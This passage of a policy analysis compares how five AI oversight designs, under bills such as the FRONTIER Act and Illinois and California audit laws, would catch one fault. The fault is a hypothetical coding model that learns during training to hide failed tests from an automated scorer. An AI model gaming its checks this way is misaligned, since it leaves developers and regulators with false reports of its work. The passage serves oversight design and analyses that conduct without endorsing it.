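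The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from enforcing laws that impose new duties on developers in auditing, transparency or incident reporting. Illinois probably could no longer enforce its audit requirement. California might still be able to enforce its two auditing laws, because they regulate auditors and impose no duties on developers.

### One fault under five designs

Suppose a developer uses a 12-week reinforcement learning run to train a model to write software, and plans to release the model in week 20. An automated scorer gives credit whenever the model's final report shows no failed tests. The model can earn this credit by fixing the program or by deleting the failures from the report. At first the model hides 5 per cent of its errors, and this share doubles every three weeks. The share reaches 20 per cent in week 6, when the pattern becomes visible in the company's training records.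 If nobody corrects the scorer, it will reach 80 per cent by the end of the run.

When the developer chooses its evaluator, how soon the evaluator could find the fault depends on the contract. An embedded team that could read training records might notice it in week 7. An outside tester who received the finished model in week 16 might catch the model hiding errors but could only guess why, and the developer would then have to repeat much of the training. If the fault could arise at any point in the year, the next annual audit under the Illinois law would be six months away on average. All three evaluators would tell the developer, and only the developer could order a change. An evaluator could compare the fault with other developers' practice only if it also worked for them and its contracts let it use what it knew.

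Illinois might learn of the badly designed scorer from the company. SB 315 requires developers to send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). But the scorer probably would not count as a critical safety incident until it contributed to one.

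A Californian licence would improve the evaluator's qualifications but would not speed up the discovery. Nobody would have to hire the evaluator, and its findings would not automatically reach the state. AB 1405 requires an auditor to give its report to the company. The annual report that an IVO sends to California's agency and legislature covers its methods, governance and funding but need not include its findings about a particular developer, so officials could still know nothing about the scorer.

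Under Hawley's bill, the Energy Department could ask for details of the training in week 6, but the developer would not have to volunteer them, so officials would need to suspect something first. It is also unclear whether they could ask so early, because the bill covers systems *trained* with more than 10^26 operations. A run planned for 1.5 × 10^26 would have used only half of that in week 6, although the bill's definition of a developer includes someone who starts such a run. More realistically, the department would test the finished model. It could then run the same test on every developer's models to see which other models hid their errors, the best comparison any of these designs offers. But it could not order the developer to retrain the model or stop its release.

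A resident government inspector might see the records in week 7 and tell headquarters the same day. Inspectors at four other developers could then check the scorers there by week 8. The law that created the inspectorate would determine whether anyone could order a repair. If the inspectorate had powers like those of the US nuclear regulator, which can order a reactor to shut down, the developer might have to correct the scorer before the habit became entrenched. But the inspector would first have to recognise the fault among the millions of entries in the developer's training records.

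An embedded private evaluator would see the fault just as early, and the FRONTIER Act sets deadlines for what follows. Suppose the IVO decides at the end of week 7 that its earlier favourable finding no longer holds:

1. By the end of week 8, it must send a supplemental report to Commerce and the developer.
2. By the end of week 9, the developer must tell the IVO what it will do.
3. By the end of week 10, the IVO must give its opinion of that plan.
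4. By the end of week 11, the developer must send Commerce its response and the IVO's opinion.

Commerce would know about the fault in week 8, when the model was hiding about 32 per cent of its errors. By the time Commerce received the developer's response, the model could be hiding 63 per cent and the run could be nearly over. Many developers would repair the scorer on the first day. But if the IVO thought the fault too small to overturn its earlier finding, it could wait for the next regular report, up to six months later.

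Commerce would also struggle to force a developer to fix a problem. The bill allows the Secretary of Commerce to suspend training, release or internal use, with fines of up to $10 million a day, but only for an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A half-trained coding model that deletes failed tests would probably not qualify. The bill penalises a developer for not replying to the IVO, but doesn't plainly penalise one that replies but declines the advice. Commerce could fill this gap, since the bill lets it write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

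The FRONTIER Act would also make these emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from improvised orders, but if the Secretary refused to act, nobody else in the executive branch could restrict a developer on that ground.

| Design | Depth | Consistency | Independence | Speed in the example | Authority |
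|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator chosen by the developer | Whatever the contract or audit law allows | Low, because terms differ | Low, because the developer chooses and often pays | Week 7 if embedded; week 16 before release; months for an annual audit | None over the developer |
| Licensed or registered auditor | Much the same | Better, if the licence sets common methods | Better, but the developer still chooses | Much the same | None over the developer |
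| Public body that tests models | Potentially great, but only on request | High | No need for the developer's business; open to political pressure | About week 16, unless it asks earlier | Can punish refusal to take part, but can't order retraining |
| Public inspectors inside developers | Great | High, if teams share methods | Same as for public testers, with added risk of familiarity | Week 7 | Depends on the law |
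| Embedded private evaluators who report to a central body | Great | Fairly high, if the central body sets methods | Low if the developer chooses; better if the central body does | Week 7; central body by week 8 | Under the FRONTIER Act, strong in an emergency and uncertain otherwise |

Where evaluators work mainly affects speed, while consistency depends more on whether someone sees the results from every developer. Evaluators can both work inside a developer and see every developer's results, but so far no American law requires both.

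### Combining the designs

A combined design could have a central body assign private evaluators to each developer, guarantee their access, compare their findings and repeat some of their work with its own small team. Developers could no longer choose a lenient evaluator or withhold records from a strict one. The body would need fewer inspectors than if it did all the evaluations itself, and someone with authority would learn about the scorer in week 8.

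It would also duplicate work. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a very large developer would need both an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework and the IVO's continuous assessment of whether that framework is adequate. Both sets of evaluators would request many of the same records and interview many of the same people. SB 813 tells California's agency to accept, where practicable, reports that a company has prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. That would save time, but the agency would give up a second review.

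Evaluators could share evidence but judge it separately. For instance, the IVO and the compliance auditor could both use one verified copy of the training records. An error in that copy would affect both, so one of them should occasionally draw its own sample.

Dividing the work can leave a fault that no one takes responsibility for. Under the split that Stein and colleagues recommend, a public body would examine the scorer's effect on the model, and a private auditor would examine whether the company's managers should have noticed. Each might reasonably assume the other was dealing with the scorer itself. The FRONTIER Act avoids one form of this problem by keeping an IVO responsible for its subcontractors' work, but Commerce and the IVO could still blame each other for a fault that both knew about.

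Evaluators who expect a second check may also try less hard. Suppose, using invented figures, that an embedded evaluator catches 60 per cent of serious faults and a central team independently catches 40 per cent. Together they catch 76 per cent, since 1 − (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.76. If each relies on the other and their rates drop to 40 and 20 per cent, they catch only 52 per cent together, less than the 60 per cent the embedded evaluator would catch alone at full effort. The central body could discourage this by recording which faults each team found and missed.

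Combining the designs also doesn't settle how serious a fault must be before the central body can order a change. If the body can act only when a catastrophe is imminent, it can't order a change to the scorer. If it could halt a run for ten days whenever an evaluator raised an alarm, ten alarms would stop training for 100 days, longer than the 12-week run, even if nine were false. A milder order would let training continue while the developer corrected the scorer and kept a checkpoint from before week 6 to return to if the alarm proved right.
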